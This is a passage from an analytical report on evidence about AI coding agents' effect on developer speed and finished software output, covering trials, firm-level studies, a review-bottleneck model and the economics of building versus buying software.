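METR also tried giving everyone the same task in a pilot, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that continues the training of an existing AI model. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

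This design solved several of the earlier problems. Participants couldn't withhold tasks that suited AI, nobody had to work without it, and METR counted only the time people spent actively working, excluding time when the agent worked alone.

The pilot compares Opus 4.6 with Fable 5, and nobody in it worked without AI, so it can't show how much faster people work with either model than by hand. If Opus 4.6 doubles a person's speed on this task, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast as working by hand. If Opus 4.6 makes no difference, Fable 5 would make them 1.8 times as fast.

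The task also suits AI unusually well, because an agent can immediately measure whether the script has become faster. METR published the pilot as an unpolished research note, and one task is weak evidence for a general figure. Still, the pilot shows that a trial of Opus 4.6 could already be out of date for people using Fable 5.

### Evidence from companies in 2026

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, two agents that developers run from a text window. Engineers chose whether to use the tools, so this wasn't a randomised trial. But it covers real work with recent agents, on a much larger scale than METR's trials.

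The researchers studied engineers who were using either tool in the week of 5 January 2026. To estimate how many pull requests these adopters would have merged without it, they used 15 months of earlier data to fit a statistical model that predicted the adopters' daily output from that of engineers who never used the tools. From January to the end of April, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. Microsoft's engineers already had the older Copilot in their code editors, so this gain is on top of any that product provided.

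As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation with a false starting date in October 2025. They found almost no difference, which suggests that the adopters weren't already pulling ahead of the others. The check can't rule out that something else changed for the adopters in January. For example, an engineer about to start a busy project has a good reason to try a new coding tool that week.

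A second analysis compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the agents on three days than in weeks when they didn't use them, and 50% more in weeks when they used them on five or more days. The agents may not have caused all of this increase. A week full of meetings leaves little time for either agents or pull requests, so the two would rise and fall together even if the agents had no effect on output. Murphy-Hill and colleagues therefore treat the result as an association.

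They also report that the gain didn't fade noticeably during the four months. An earlier study of Cursor found that the gain from using it disappeared by the third month, so this is some evidence that the gain from newer agents isn't just a novelty effect. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced the study. They found a larger gain for Copilot CLI, Microsoft's own product, than for Claude Code, but engineers may have used the two for different work.

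Agents did less well in a smaller comparison in the robotics industry, described in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026). Developers with little experience of agents worked on a set of tasks on two days. Results with an agent were at least as good as results without AI on both days for only one task, which involved a lot of repetitive code. By the second day, the agents' disadvantage in code quality had shrunk, but most of the gap in whether the software worked remained.

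Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a 2026 agent outside software companies. The trial gave 400 social scientists free use of Claude Code. Six months later, they had begun 14% more empirical projects than the control group but hadn't submitted or posted more papers.

This may be partly because the two groups didn't differ much in their use of AI. Of those with free access, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering Claude Code to people who could already get AI elsewhere. Six months is also a short time to finish a research paper. Still, the group with free access started more projects without finishing more papers, as one would expect if the agent sped up only some of the work.

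### How large is the speed-up now?

Developers using agents in late 2026 are probably faster on average than they would be without AI, but the size of the gain is unclear from these studies. The late-2025 trial points to a small one and probably underestimates it. Microsoft's data suggests that keen users of early-2026 agents produced about a quarter more pull requests. The models have improved since then, and METR's pilot shows that a newer model can make a large difference on a suitable task.

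Developers' own estimates are much higher. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speed-up of 3 times, but when it asked about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The difference may arise because people use some of the extra speed on tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers in the first trial had misjudged their own speed.

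Some large productivity claims are based on output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argued in July that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents make Anthropic's individual researchers more than twice as productive. That may well be right for people who build these models and use them constantly, but an ordinary company's developers may not gain as much.

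Averaging the published trials won't give a current figure either. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covers 14 productivity studies, ten of them randomised, but all were published between 2022 and 2025, and half took place in laboratories.

The 19% slowdown is a poor guide to how today's agents affect developers' speed, for similar reasons. It was measured with experts using early-2025 models on large projects they knew extremely well. When ten of the same developers took part again several months later, the estimate changed from a slowdown to a speedup. METR no longer treats the original result as current, and thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than they had been a year before.

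It is also a poor guide to building a new internal application, such as the oven company's customer-records system. That project would start with no old code and no experts who know every part of it, so the main reasons for the slowdown wouldn't apply at first. They might apply after a few years, once the system had grown and its developers knew it well.

The developers' mistaken belief that AI had saved them time still matters because companies still often judge these tools by asking their users. Even an accurate measure of coding speed would not show how much more software reaches users. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that code review limited the gains from agents across 718 firms. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study in which developers wrote much more code with AI without a matching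 rise in new releases.

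## How much of the extra code becomes finished software?

Two large 2026 studies, one of public code and one of work inside companies, measured how much of the gain remains at each stage from the first lines of code to finished work. In the company data, finished work may not have risen.

### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They measured the effects of autocomplete, interactive agents that a developer supervises in real time, and autonomous agents that complete a task alone and submit a pull request.

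Work on GitHub passes through several stages. Developers write lines of code in files and save their changes in batches called commits. A pull request usually contains several commits. Each project has a repository, which holds all its code and is the source of its releases. The researchers counted at every stage, so they could see where the gain shrinks.

Developers often adopt a new tool when they are busy, so comparing them with the average developer would overstate the tool's effect. The researchers instead paired each adopter with a similar developer who never adopted the tool and who made a pull request on the same date one year earlier. If someone started using Claude Code on 10 June 2025, their partner would be someone who made a pull request on 10 June 2024. Going back a year avoids partners who were using AI without leaving a public trace. The drawback is that any other changes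 between the two years affect only the adopters.

The researchers compared each person's output with their own average in the 11 weeks before adoption. People experiment a lot with a new tool at first, so the main results, shown here, come from weeks 21 to 30.

| Tool | Lines of code | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Repositories | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +51% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
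| Interactive agents | +741% | +187% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents | +658% | +52% | +34% | +72% | +14% | No separate figure |
| All three combined | +1,630% | +290% | +180% | +150% | +50% | +30% |

Commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% once interactive agents are added and 180% once autonomous agents are added too, while releases rise by only 30%. The combined figures add up effects on different groups of developers, some in 2022 and others in 2025. The researchers didn't follow anyone from no AI to all three tools. Autonomous agents have no release figure because they can't issue releases themselves.

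Lines of code are the least informative measure because agents tend to write wordy code. But the gain is also smaller for releases than for commits, and wordiness affects those two counts much less. The average commit didn't get shorter either, so developers weren't simply splitting the same work into more commits.

Release counts can also miss gains. Most developers had made no releases in the weeks before adoption, and the researchers excluded them because a percentage change from zero is meaningless. The results therefore leave out anyone who published a first program thanks to an agent. A team that kept releasing once a month would also show no gain, even if each release contained twice as many new features.

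The 20% increase for interactive agents is also an average of very different results. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code adopters but barely changed among adopters of GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex. The study can't show whether the difference comes from the tools or from the people who chose them.

### Could the adopters simply have been busier?

Before adoption, the adopters and their partners followed similar trends at every stage, so the adopters weren't already pulling ahead. But an adopter might still have started a big project the same week they began using the tool.

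To test for this, the researchers repeated the analysis with two products that don't use AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, were much more active for a few weeks, but the researchers found no lasting effect. Developers who adopted Docker, which packages a program so that it runs the same way on different machines, made 23% more commits in the long run. Docker itself may have caused some of that increase, so the researchers treat 23% as an upper limit on the effect of busy periods, far below the 109% for interactive agents.

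The timing of the gains is also consistent with AI causing them. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain levelled off, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete in 2022 had the same model throughout, and their gain didn't grow after the initial increase. This suggests that better models mattered more than practice.

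These percentages are averages across developers, however, so a company shouldn't expect its total commits to double. Suppose one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. In the study, interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter. The 62% figure is probably the better estimate for people who write code all day.

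Demirer and colleagues relied partly on confidential data from Microsoft, and Demirer and Musolff are paid research consultants for the company. Microsoft would presumably have preferred a larger effect on releases, so that part of the result is easier to trust.

### Inside 718 firms

Chen and Stratton studied company work instead. The August 2026 version of their paper uses about 300 million work events from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering teams' work. They cover code, meetings and tasks in Jira, where teams list their work and mark it as resolved. Teams normally mark a task as resolved once the code is in live use, so resolved tasks are closer to finished software than pull requests.

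Because the firms adopted AI at different times, Chen and Stratton could use a difference-in-differences design, comparing firms that had adopted it with firms that hadn't yet. They argue that the timing depends largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take, which may have little to do with a firm's growth. That is plausible, but a firm that rushes to adopt agents may also be changing other things.

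Coding assistants raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the increase in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%.

But neither resolved tasks nor completed "epics" (Jira's name for whole projects or features) increased by a statistically significant amount. For agents, the August estimates ruled out an increase in output of more than 12%. Teams might have been taking on bigger tasks, which would hide a gain, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. The average predicted time didn't change.

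Code review seems to account for much of the difference. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

Chen and Stratton replaced the 12% ceiling three months later, in November, when they revised the paper using data on 720,542 developers at 655 firms, according to Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026). The new data runs to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that the estimated increase from agents has grown to 44% for lines of code and 36% for pull requests. The estimated increase in resolved tasks is 13.7%, which is borderline statistically significant. Agents therefore probably increase finished work at these firms, but by less than half as much as they increase pull requests.

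The revision also reports that the time from submitting a pull request to approval rose by 56%. Changes waited about 60% longer for a reviewer, and the review took almost 60% longer. This resembles the queue in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, where waits grow quickly as a team approaches its capacity.

Firms responded by shifting labour from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labour fell by 23% and review labour rose by 43%. The number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, so reviewers may be catching many of the extra mistakes. After reading the paper, Woodruff retracted an earlier claim that most teams deal with large amounts of AI code by approving it with little scrutiny. But Woodruff suspects that firms willing to pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most.

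The August version found no significant effect on employment. For agents, it ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, which is fairly precise. The estimate for engineers is imprecise. It ruled out only falls of more than 13.8%, so it is compatible with an average loss of one engineer in ten.

### The bottleneck model

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with the work done at this one. Review, for example, combines submitted code with reviewers' effort. If AI multiplies the incoming code by $A$ and the work at the next stage stays the same, that stage's output is multiplied by

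$$G=\left[\theta A^{\rho}+(1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

The weight $\theta$ measures how much the stage depends on incoming code. If it is 0.5, a 1% increase in code raises output by about 0.5%. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human work. If $\sigma$ is above 1, enough code can make up for almost any shortage. If it is close to zero, extra code is nearly useless without more human work, just as ten bicycle frames and two wheels make only one bicycle.

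Demirer and colleagues estimate that $\sigma$ is about 0.25, which makes $\rho$ equal to −3. Suppose, purely for illustration, that code and human work have equal weights, so $\theta$ is 0.5. If AI multiplies the amount of code by 2.8, then

$$G=\left[0.5\times 2.8^{-3}+0.5\right]^{-1/3}\approx 1.24$$

With 2.8 times the code, output rises by 24%. With unlimited code, the first term in the brackets falls to zero and $G$ is about 1.26, so output rises by 26%, only two percentage points more. If the firm instead keeps 2.8 times the code and adds 10% more human work, such as reviewing, output rises by roughly a further 9%.

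The weight that best fits the data is 0.75 rather than 0.5. Demirer and colleagues chose it using the autocomplete results alone, because writing code is the only stage that autocomplete directly speeds up. At a single stage, this weight gives a larger gain than 0.5 does, and 2.8 times the code raises output by 52%. But code must pass through five more stages before release, and the gain shrinks at each one.

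The next table starts with the 228% increase in lines of code from autocomplete and applies the formula five times.

| Stage | Gain from the formula | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Repositories | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

Even with unlimited code, the formula gives only about a 9% increase in releases. If the model is right, autocomplete had already produced nearly all the gain possible from faster code-writing alone, and further gains have to come from the stages after coding.

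Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, about twice what the model allows for a tool that only speeds up code-writing. Demirer and colleagues think this is because agents also help with later work, such as summarising changes for reviewers. Autonomous agents prepare whole pull requests, which would explain why they raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%.

The close fit isn't strong evidence for the model, since the researchers chose two parameters to match five numbers. They call the model highly stylised and the results suggestive. The model also assumes the amount of human work at each later stage stays fixed, but the firms in Chen and Stratton's data moved people from coding to review. A firm that does this could exceed the model's ceilings.

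### Why the two studies give such different figures

The 180% increase in commits overstates the gap because it combines three generations of tools. A gap still remains in the fairer comparison, between the 109% rise for interactive agents on GitHub and the 20% rise for agents in the August company data.

Part of the reason is that Demirer and colleagues followed individual adopters, while Chen and Stratton followed whole firms, including staff who rarely or never used the tools. If 25 of a firm's 100 equally productive engineers start using an agent and each makes 80% more commits, the firm's total rises by only 20%. In an earlier analysis of Jellyfish data, Chen and Stratton counted a firm as an adopter from the date it began using a business licence for Copilot or Cursor, when many of its engineers may not yet have tried either.

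But this can't be the whole explanation. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also followed individual adopters of agents, in their case at Microsoft, and found a 24% gain in pull requests. The comparable gain on GitHub is 65%.

The kind of work probably matters too. Demirer and colleagues studied only public code, much of which people write in their spare time. A hobbyist with an agent can start and publish a new project without asking anyone, while an engineer at a company usually works on assigned tasks and needs a colleague to approve the result.

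The early adopters on GitHub were also unusual. Demirer and colleagues identified Claude Code users by looking for a configuration file that the tool reads, so they mostly found people who had taken the trouble to set it up. These users made 199% more commits, while users of GitHub's own interactive agent made 43% more. The researchers suggest that the Claude Code users may have been more sophisticated programmers who would have gained more from any tool.

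Companies were slower to hand whole tasks to agents. Platform Engineering (2026) reports that, in Jellyfish's data, autonomous agents handled only about 1% of pull requests at the median company and about 10% among the tenth of companies that used them most.

The estimates for finished work are much closer together, at 20% more releases on GitHub and 13.7% more resolved tasks at the firms. A release and a Jira task are different things, so the similarity may partly be coincidence. But both increases are far smaller than the amount of extra code would suggest.

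### More apps, but no more use of them

Agents now visibly affect total activity on GitHub. By early 2026, Claude Code had signed or written more than 5% of all public commits, and merged pull requests had risen well above their earlier trend. Demirer and colleagues therefore used data from four app marketplaces to check whether more software was also reaching the public.

| Marketplace | New apps per month before agents | New apps per month in 2026 |
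|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 | About 100,000 |
| Google Play | 42,000, after years of decline | About 60,000 |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 in 2023 | About 13,000 |
| SourceForge | No clear trend change | No acceleration |

Agents may not explain all of this. The number of new Chrome extensions, for instance, began to increase in 2024, before the main coding agents came out. Extensions are usually small programs, so autocomplete may have been enough to help their developers.

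To measure use, the researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. They had these figures for every marketplace except SourceForge. Total use was roughly flat for new apps in Apple's and Google's stores. It fell for Chrome extensions, but that decline began before agents arrived.

A growing share of new apps also attracted few users. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. On the Chrome store, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

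Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps brought consumers little benefit. Total use did not rise, as it would have if the apps had included a few big hits or thousands of small successes. They also reject the possibility that people switched to new apps that suited them better, because more of the new apps failed to find even a small audience.

That last step is weaker than the rest, because the number of successful apps can rise while their share falls. If new apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would still rise by a third, from 8,400 to 11,200. Some users could have found a better app even though most of the new ones failed.

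Flat use doesn't prove that the new apps are bad. People have limited time to look for apps, and a good one can go unnoticed among 100,000 others. Three months may also be too short to judge them, because developers often improve an app after the first users complain. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether use is flat because the apps are poor or because people haven't noticed them.

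None of this data includes software made only for internal use, which is a larger problem for companies thinking of building their own. The oven company's customer-records system would never appear in an app store. If all 30 salespeople used it every day, it would be a success, but an Android app with 30 downloads would fall below the study's threshold for even a small audience. Internal tools also don't need to be discovered, because a manager can tell people to use them. The marketplace evidence therefore can't settle whether internal tools are useful.

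### Could agents also do the reviewing and testing?

If review is the main limit, agents that review code could be more valuable than agents that write it faster. According to Woodruff, Chen and Stratton used their own model to simulate the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341%. Because the model is simplified, the difference between these projections is more informative than either number.

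Agents already review a lot of code. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub figures showing that Copilot has done more than 60 million reviews and that an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on the site. In Chen and Stratton's revised data, 79% of firms had adopted AI review tools, but people did most of the reviewing and approval times still rose. Either the tools weren't yet good enough to replace much human review, or firms didn't trust them to.

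Part of the difficulty is that reviewers need to know the code. In the revised data, people already familiar with the code did 83% of reviews. A firm can't quickly hire more people with that knowledge. An agent can read the whole codebase in minutes, but it lacks any knowledge about the code that nobody wrote down.

According to AAIF, A Place for Mom built a platform called Grace with agents from the start, and several agents reviewed each change in ten stages. Over ten months, the team produced 3,478 pull requests and merged 2,822 (81%). This shows that a team can keep up a fast pace with agents doing much of the checking. But there is no comparison with a similar team that relied on human reviewers, and merging a pull request doesn't guarantee that the code is good.

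Automated checking works best when a program has a clear standard of correctness, as the Bun rewrite did. Without one, an agent reviewing another agent's code may share its misunderstanding and approve its mistakes.

Another risk is that firms will speed up review by doing less of it. Woodruff points out that a manager can cut approval times by improving tests and keeping changes small, or by letting one model approve another's work without anyone understanding it. Both look the same on a chart of approval times, and the difference may not become clear until something breaks months later.

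Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports that Demirer advises managers to start with how work is organised. He recommends smaller teams, which need less coordination, and moving the people this frees to later stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. He also suggests using AI to cut the paperwork around approvals. The firms in Chen and Stratton's data seem to have begun some of this reorganisation when they moved labour from coding to review.

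AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter about the effects of AI, divides software work into deciding what to make, making it and delivering it. It argues that better models alone won't automate the deciding or the delivering. The evidence so far partly supports this view, since finished work has risen much less than code. But the gain in releases was twice as large with interactive agents as with autocomplete, so AI can help somewhat with the later stages.

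Better agents could therefore loosen the bottleneck a lot or only a little, depending on its cause. At the oven company, one agent could test that every discount above 10% goes to a manager for approval, and a second could check the test, but neither can determine whether 10% is the right limit.

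## When does building cost less than buying?

Agents have made code much cheaper to write, but a company that builds its own software also pays for planning, data migration, hosting and years of upkeep. Whether building saves money depends on the size of those other costs and on what the vendor charges. Building is cheaper when

$$\frac{K}{N}+U+H+A+L\;<\;S+P$$

The left side is the yearly cost of building and running the software, and the right side is the yearly cost of renting it. Malo and colleagues use a longer version that adds up each option's cost over a fixed number of months. This version spreads the one-off cost over the years of use, which makes it easier to compare with an annual bill.

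| Term | What it covers | Effect of coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| $K$, one-off cost | Deciding what to build, writing and checking it, moving old data, retraining staff | Much cheaper code, smaller savings on the rest |
| $N$, years of use | How long the software lasts before the company replaces it | Unclear |
| $U$, upkeep | Staff time spent on faults, security patches and changes | Some saving |
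| $H$, hosting | Servers, storage, sending email | Almost none |
| $A$, AI usage | Model charges for upkeep and for any AI features | A new cost |
| $L$, expected losses | The yearly chance of a failure times what it would cost | Could go either way |
| $S$, subscription | The vendor's bill | Lower if vendors cut prices |
| $P$, poor fit | Workarounds, administration, features the vendor doesn't offer | Lower if agents can build add-ons |

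Klotz expects agents to take over some routine bug-fixing and monitoring, while people still oversee security, check quality and adapt the software to new needs.

Losses from failures are easy to leave out because in most years there are none. If a home-built system has a 5% chance each year of a failure that costs $100,000, the company should count $5,000 a year. Vendors' products fail too, so only the difference in expected losses between building and buying matters.

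### Why companies came to buy software

Software is expensive to develop and very cheap to copy, so a vendor can divide its development costs among its customers. Suppose the vendor of the oven company's customer-records system spends $20 million a year on development and has 2,000 customers, so each customer's share is $10,000 a year. If the oven company needs only 1% of what the vendor develops, and could develop it just as efficiently, the work would still cost $200,000 a year, or 20 times its share.

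But buying from an efficient specialist also has costs. As Klotz recounts, the economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because some work costs less to organise internally than through the market. Oliver Williamson later identified three things that affect which is cheaper: how specialised an investment is to one relationship, how hard the contract is to write and enforce, and how often the transaction recurs.

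Specialisation makes it expensive for a customer to switch vendors. Suppose the oven company has spent years adapting its rented system, and switching to another would cost $60,000. The vendor could then charge up to $12,000 a year more than a rival for five years before switching saved money. Economists call this hold-up. The risk is smaller when many vendors sell a standard product, so the theory favours buying standard software and building software that fits only one company.

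The theory has some support. Klotz summarises a 2009 review of 191 articles on IT outsourcing, which found that specialisation was among the most consistent predictors of whether firms kept work in-house. The evidence predates coding agents and mostly concerns hiring contractors rather than subscribing to a finished product.

Klotz argues that coding agents make building worthwhile for less specialised needs than before, because a company can now afford software that suits only itself. The company owns its code but becomes dependent on an outside AI provider, which it pays to help change the code and which can usually see it. Klotz considers this less binding than dependence on a software vendor, since the company can take the same code to a rival model.

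### What changes the answer for a $40,000 subscription

Suppose the oven company pays $40,000 a year for its 30 seats, or about $1,333 each, and a replacement would cost $1,200 a year in hosting and AI usage. These figures come from a customer story about a startup that built its own system, published by Lovable, which sells the tool the startup used. The $1,200 excludes the time of the startup's head of finance, who maintains the system alongside other work.

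Building saves $38,800 before staff time is counted. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, upkeep cancels that saving once it takes 19% of the engineer's time, or about one day a week. This limit applies only to time beyond what the company already spends administering the rented product. If that takes half a day a week, the company breaks even when its own product takes about a day and a half.

That calculation leaves out the cost of the first version. If planning, building, migration and retraining take 600 hours at $100 an hour, the first version costs $60,000, or $12,000 a year over five years of use. The limit on upkeep then falls to 13% of an engineer's time. The next table shows how the limit changes with the number of seats and the years of use.

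| Seats | Yearly subscription | Limit if used for 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $13,333 | Building always loses | 0.1% | 3% |
| 30 | $40,000 | 4% | 13% | 16% |
| 100 | $133,333 | 51% | 60% | 63% |

The number of seats matters most. With ten seats, building barely breaks even over five years, even if the software needs no upkeep. With 100 seats, building saves money after two years even if upkeep takes half of an engineer's time. How long the company uses the software matters a lot at 30 seats but much less at 100, where the one-off cost of building is small compared with the subscription.

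If agents cut the $60,000 development cost to zero, the oven company would save only another $12,000 a year, slightly less than it would save if it had ten more seats to replace.

The table overstates the case for building at large companies, which often get discounts and need more from their software. Lequin (2026), in *Can we replace a $150k Looker with a bucket of HTML files?*, puts the cost of a data-dashboard product at about $150,000 a year for roughly 300 seats. That is about $500 a seat, much less than the oven company pays, but the total would still cover three quarters of an engineer's annual cost.

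This estimate is too pessimistic if the vendor keeps raising its price. Tech Brew cites research by Gartner, an advisory firm, which found that customers often faced increases of 10% to 20% when they renewed. A $40,000 subscription that rises by 10% a year averages about $48,800 a year over five years. At 30 seats, this would raise the limit on upkeep from 13% to 18%.

A company without engineers also can't hire one for only 13% of a full-time job. It has to pay a contractor, give the work to someone with another job, or hire an engineer and build several tools to fill the time. Lequin's employer had three data engineers who already ran servers, a sign-in system and a database with permissions for each user. One of them built the first version of a dashboard-sharing service in an afternoon, though the team later had to redesign its security, which added to the one-off cost. The oven company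 would first have to set up much of the infrastructure that Lequin's employer already had.

### How much upkeep should a company expect?

Whether 13% of an engineer is enough depends on the system, and good measurements are scarce. Klotz gives the usual rule of thumb that 60–80% of a program's lifetime cost comes after initial development, with some estimates as low as 40%. The rule rests on books from 1980, 1981 and 2002, all written long before coding agents, and the first two before web software. *what you cant vibe code* (2026) puts the share at 60–90%, including new features, outages and growth in the number of users.

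In the oven company's five-year example, building costs the same as buying if upkeep is 69% of the combined cost of development and upkeep, which is close to the middle of Klotz's range. At 60%, upkeep costs $18,000 a year and building saves $8,800 a year. At 80%, upkeep costs $48,000 a year and building costs $21,200 a year more than buying. So even if the rule of thumb still holds, it is too imprecise to show which option costs less.

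The old figure for upkeep's share of a program's cost probably no longer holds, because that share also depends on how much the first version cost. Suppose a program used to cost $30,000 to develop and $70,000 to maintain. If agents cut development to $10,000 and leave upkeep unchanged, upkeep's share rises from 70% to 88%, but the total falls by only a fifth. Klotz's main objection to the idea that cheap code will end commercial software is that most of the cost comes after the first version.

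However, some of the upkeep counted in these estimates is optional. A company has to patch a security hole, but it can refuse a request for a new chart. A vendor with thousands of customers will receive many more such requests than an internal team with 30 users, so the old figures could overstate the upkeep a small internal tool needs.

Fivetran's *We built our own status page with AI* (2026) gives unusually detailed costs for replacing commercial software. Fivetran, a data company, had rented a web page that showed whether its services were working and notified about 26,000 subscribers when they weren't. The vendor, Atlassian, charged per subscriber, for a total of about $65,000 a year. Fivetran's engineers also spent at least $10,000 worth of time a year on the page, which loaded slowly and sometimes failed to update.

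Two engineers replaced it in about four months with the help of coding agents. They spent 300 hours on requirements, specifications and setting up the agents, and 162 hours producing a first version. Getting that version ready for customers took another 587 hours, more than all the earlier work combined. Much of that time was spent on sign-in, connections to other systems, moving the subscribers and fixing small faults.

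At an assumed $100 an hour, Fivetran put the total at $109,500, of which at most $4,500 was for AI usage. Malo and colleagues report that the cost of reaching a fixed score on one coding benchmark fell from $186.50 to $4.80 in eight months, but even free models would have saved Fivetran only about 4%.

Fivetran expects upkeep to take a tenth of an engineer's time and prices this at $10,000 a year. At its own hourly rate, a tenth of a full-time job costs nearer $20,000. With that correction and around $3,600 for hosting, the formula gives the following result:

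| Years of use | Yearly cost of building | Yearly cost of renting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $78,350 | $75,000 |
| 5 | $45,500 | $75,000 |

Building costs slightly more than buying over two years but saves $29,500 a year over five, before counting any losses from failure. Upkeep and hosting would make up 52% of the cost of building if the program lasts five years and 68% if it lasts ten.

These figures are rough. Fivetran took the hours from estimates attached to tasks and left out management, testing and design time that it hadn't tracked separately. It also published the upkeep forecast within weeks of launch, too early to know how much work the page would need in its third year.

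Fivetran counts the 300 hours of preparation as a one-off investment that will help with its next project. That seems right for the 160 hours spent setting up the agents, but most of the other 140 went into requirements and specifications for this particular page.

It also advises a company that pays only $10,000 a year to keep buying. Fivetran estimates that running the replacement costs at least $12,400 a year, so such a company would lose money by switching even if the agents built everything for free.

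### Do vendors keep their advantage?

The Pragmatic Engineer's *I replaced a $120/year micro-SaaS in 20 minutes with LLM-generated code* describes one case where building cost less than buying. It expresses scepticism about the general argument that companies subscribe because buying is cheaper than building, so most vendors will lose their customers as AI makes building much cheaper. At $100 an hour, 20 minutes of an engineer's time costs $33, which the cancelled subscription recovers in under four months. But $120 covers only 72 minutes of that time, so fixing one awkward fault could cancel a year's saving.

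A second part of the argument is that customers pay for features they never use. In PYMNTS's *SMBs Swap Pricey SaaS Contracts for AI-Built Apps*, the chief revenue officer of the startup in the $40,000 example said that nobody there had used Salesforce to its full potential. This is plausible, but it is a manager's impression with no usage figures to support it.

Unused features may favor building more because a company can leave them out of its own version than because they raise the vendor's price. In the example of the vendor with 2,000 customers, the oven company's share of all development is only $10,000, so unused features account for at most a quarter of its $40,000 bill. Copying the whole product would cost the oven company 100 times as much as copying the 1% it uses.

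Vendors can use coding agents too. If agents cut development costs by 80% for everyone, the oven company could develop its 1% for $40,000 a year instead of $200,000, and its share of the vendor's development bill would fall from $10,000 to $2,000. Developing the software itself would still cost the company 20 times as much as that share, but the difference would shrink from $190,000 to $38,000.

That smaller gap matters because the subscription also has to cover support, sales, hosting and profit. If the vendor passed on its entire saving, the price would fall by $8,000, to $32,000, and buying would still be cheaper. If agents cut development costs by 90% instead, the oven company could do the work for $20,000, while the vendor's price would fall only to $31,000. Building would then cost less if hosting and expected losses came to less than $11,000 a year. Klotz also argues, without giving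 figures, that vendors keep the advantage of sharing costs but that it shrinks as those costs fall.

Vendors may not pass on the saving. Klotz thinks they are more likely to spend it on new features, which do little for a customer who doesn't use most of the existing ones.

On the other hand, a vendor can cut its price by more than its costs have fallen. Serving one more customer costs it little, so it may accept a small profit rather than lose the customer. If the oven company could credibly build a replacement for $35,000 a year, the vendor might offer to renew at $34,000, which would save the company $6,000 a year without building anything. Malo and colleagues expect this pressure on prices to appear before many customers leave. Faisal Masud of HP, which sells software subscriptions itself, also predicted in March 2026 that customers would negotiate lower prices, according to Tech Brew,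 but Gartner was still reporting price increases at that time.

Some products are already so cheap that their vendors hardly need to respond. Cornelißen (2026), in *Selbst bauen statt lizenzieren*, calculated that Asana, a project-management product, has a list price for 50 users of $6,594 a year on a basic plan and $14,994 on a more advanced one. At $100 an hour, the price of the basic plan would cover about 66 hours of upkeep a year, or little more than an hour a week. Cornelißen reports a German podcaster's view that a tool like Monday.com is now cheaper to build than it was for the company that invented it, but that building one is still not cheaper than buying a licence. At these prices, the podcaster is probably right about most companies with 50 users.

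### What else could the engineers be doing?

An engineer's salary may understate the cost of assigning that engineer to an internal tool. Bobby Mukherjee, who runs the IT consultancy Loka, argues in the PYMNTS article that replacing purchased software takes engineers away from work that sets the business apart. If the engineer in the $40,000 example would otherwise produce $400,000 worth of improvements to the company's own product, the share of the engineer's time that upkeep can take before building costs more than buying falls from 19% to just under 10%, even if the first version is free.

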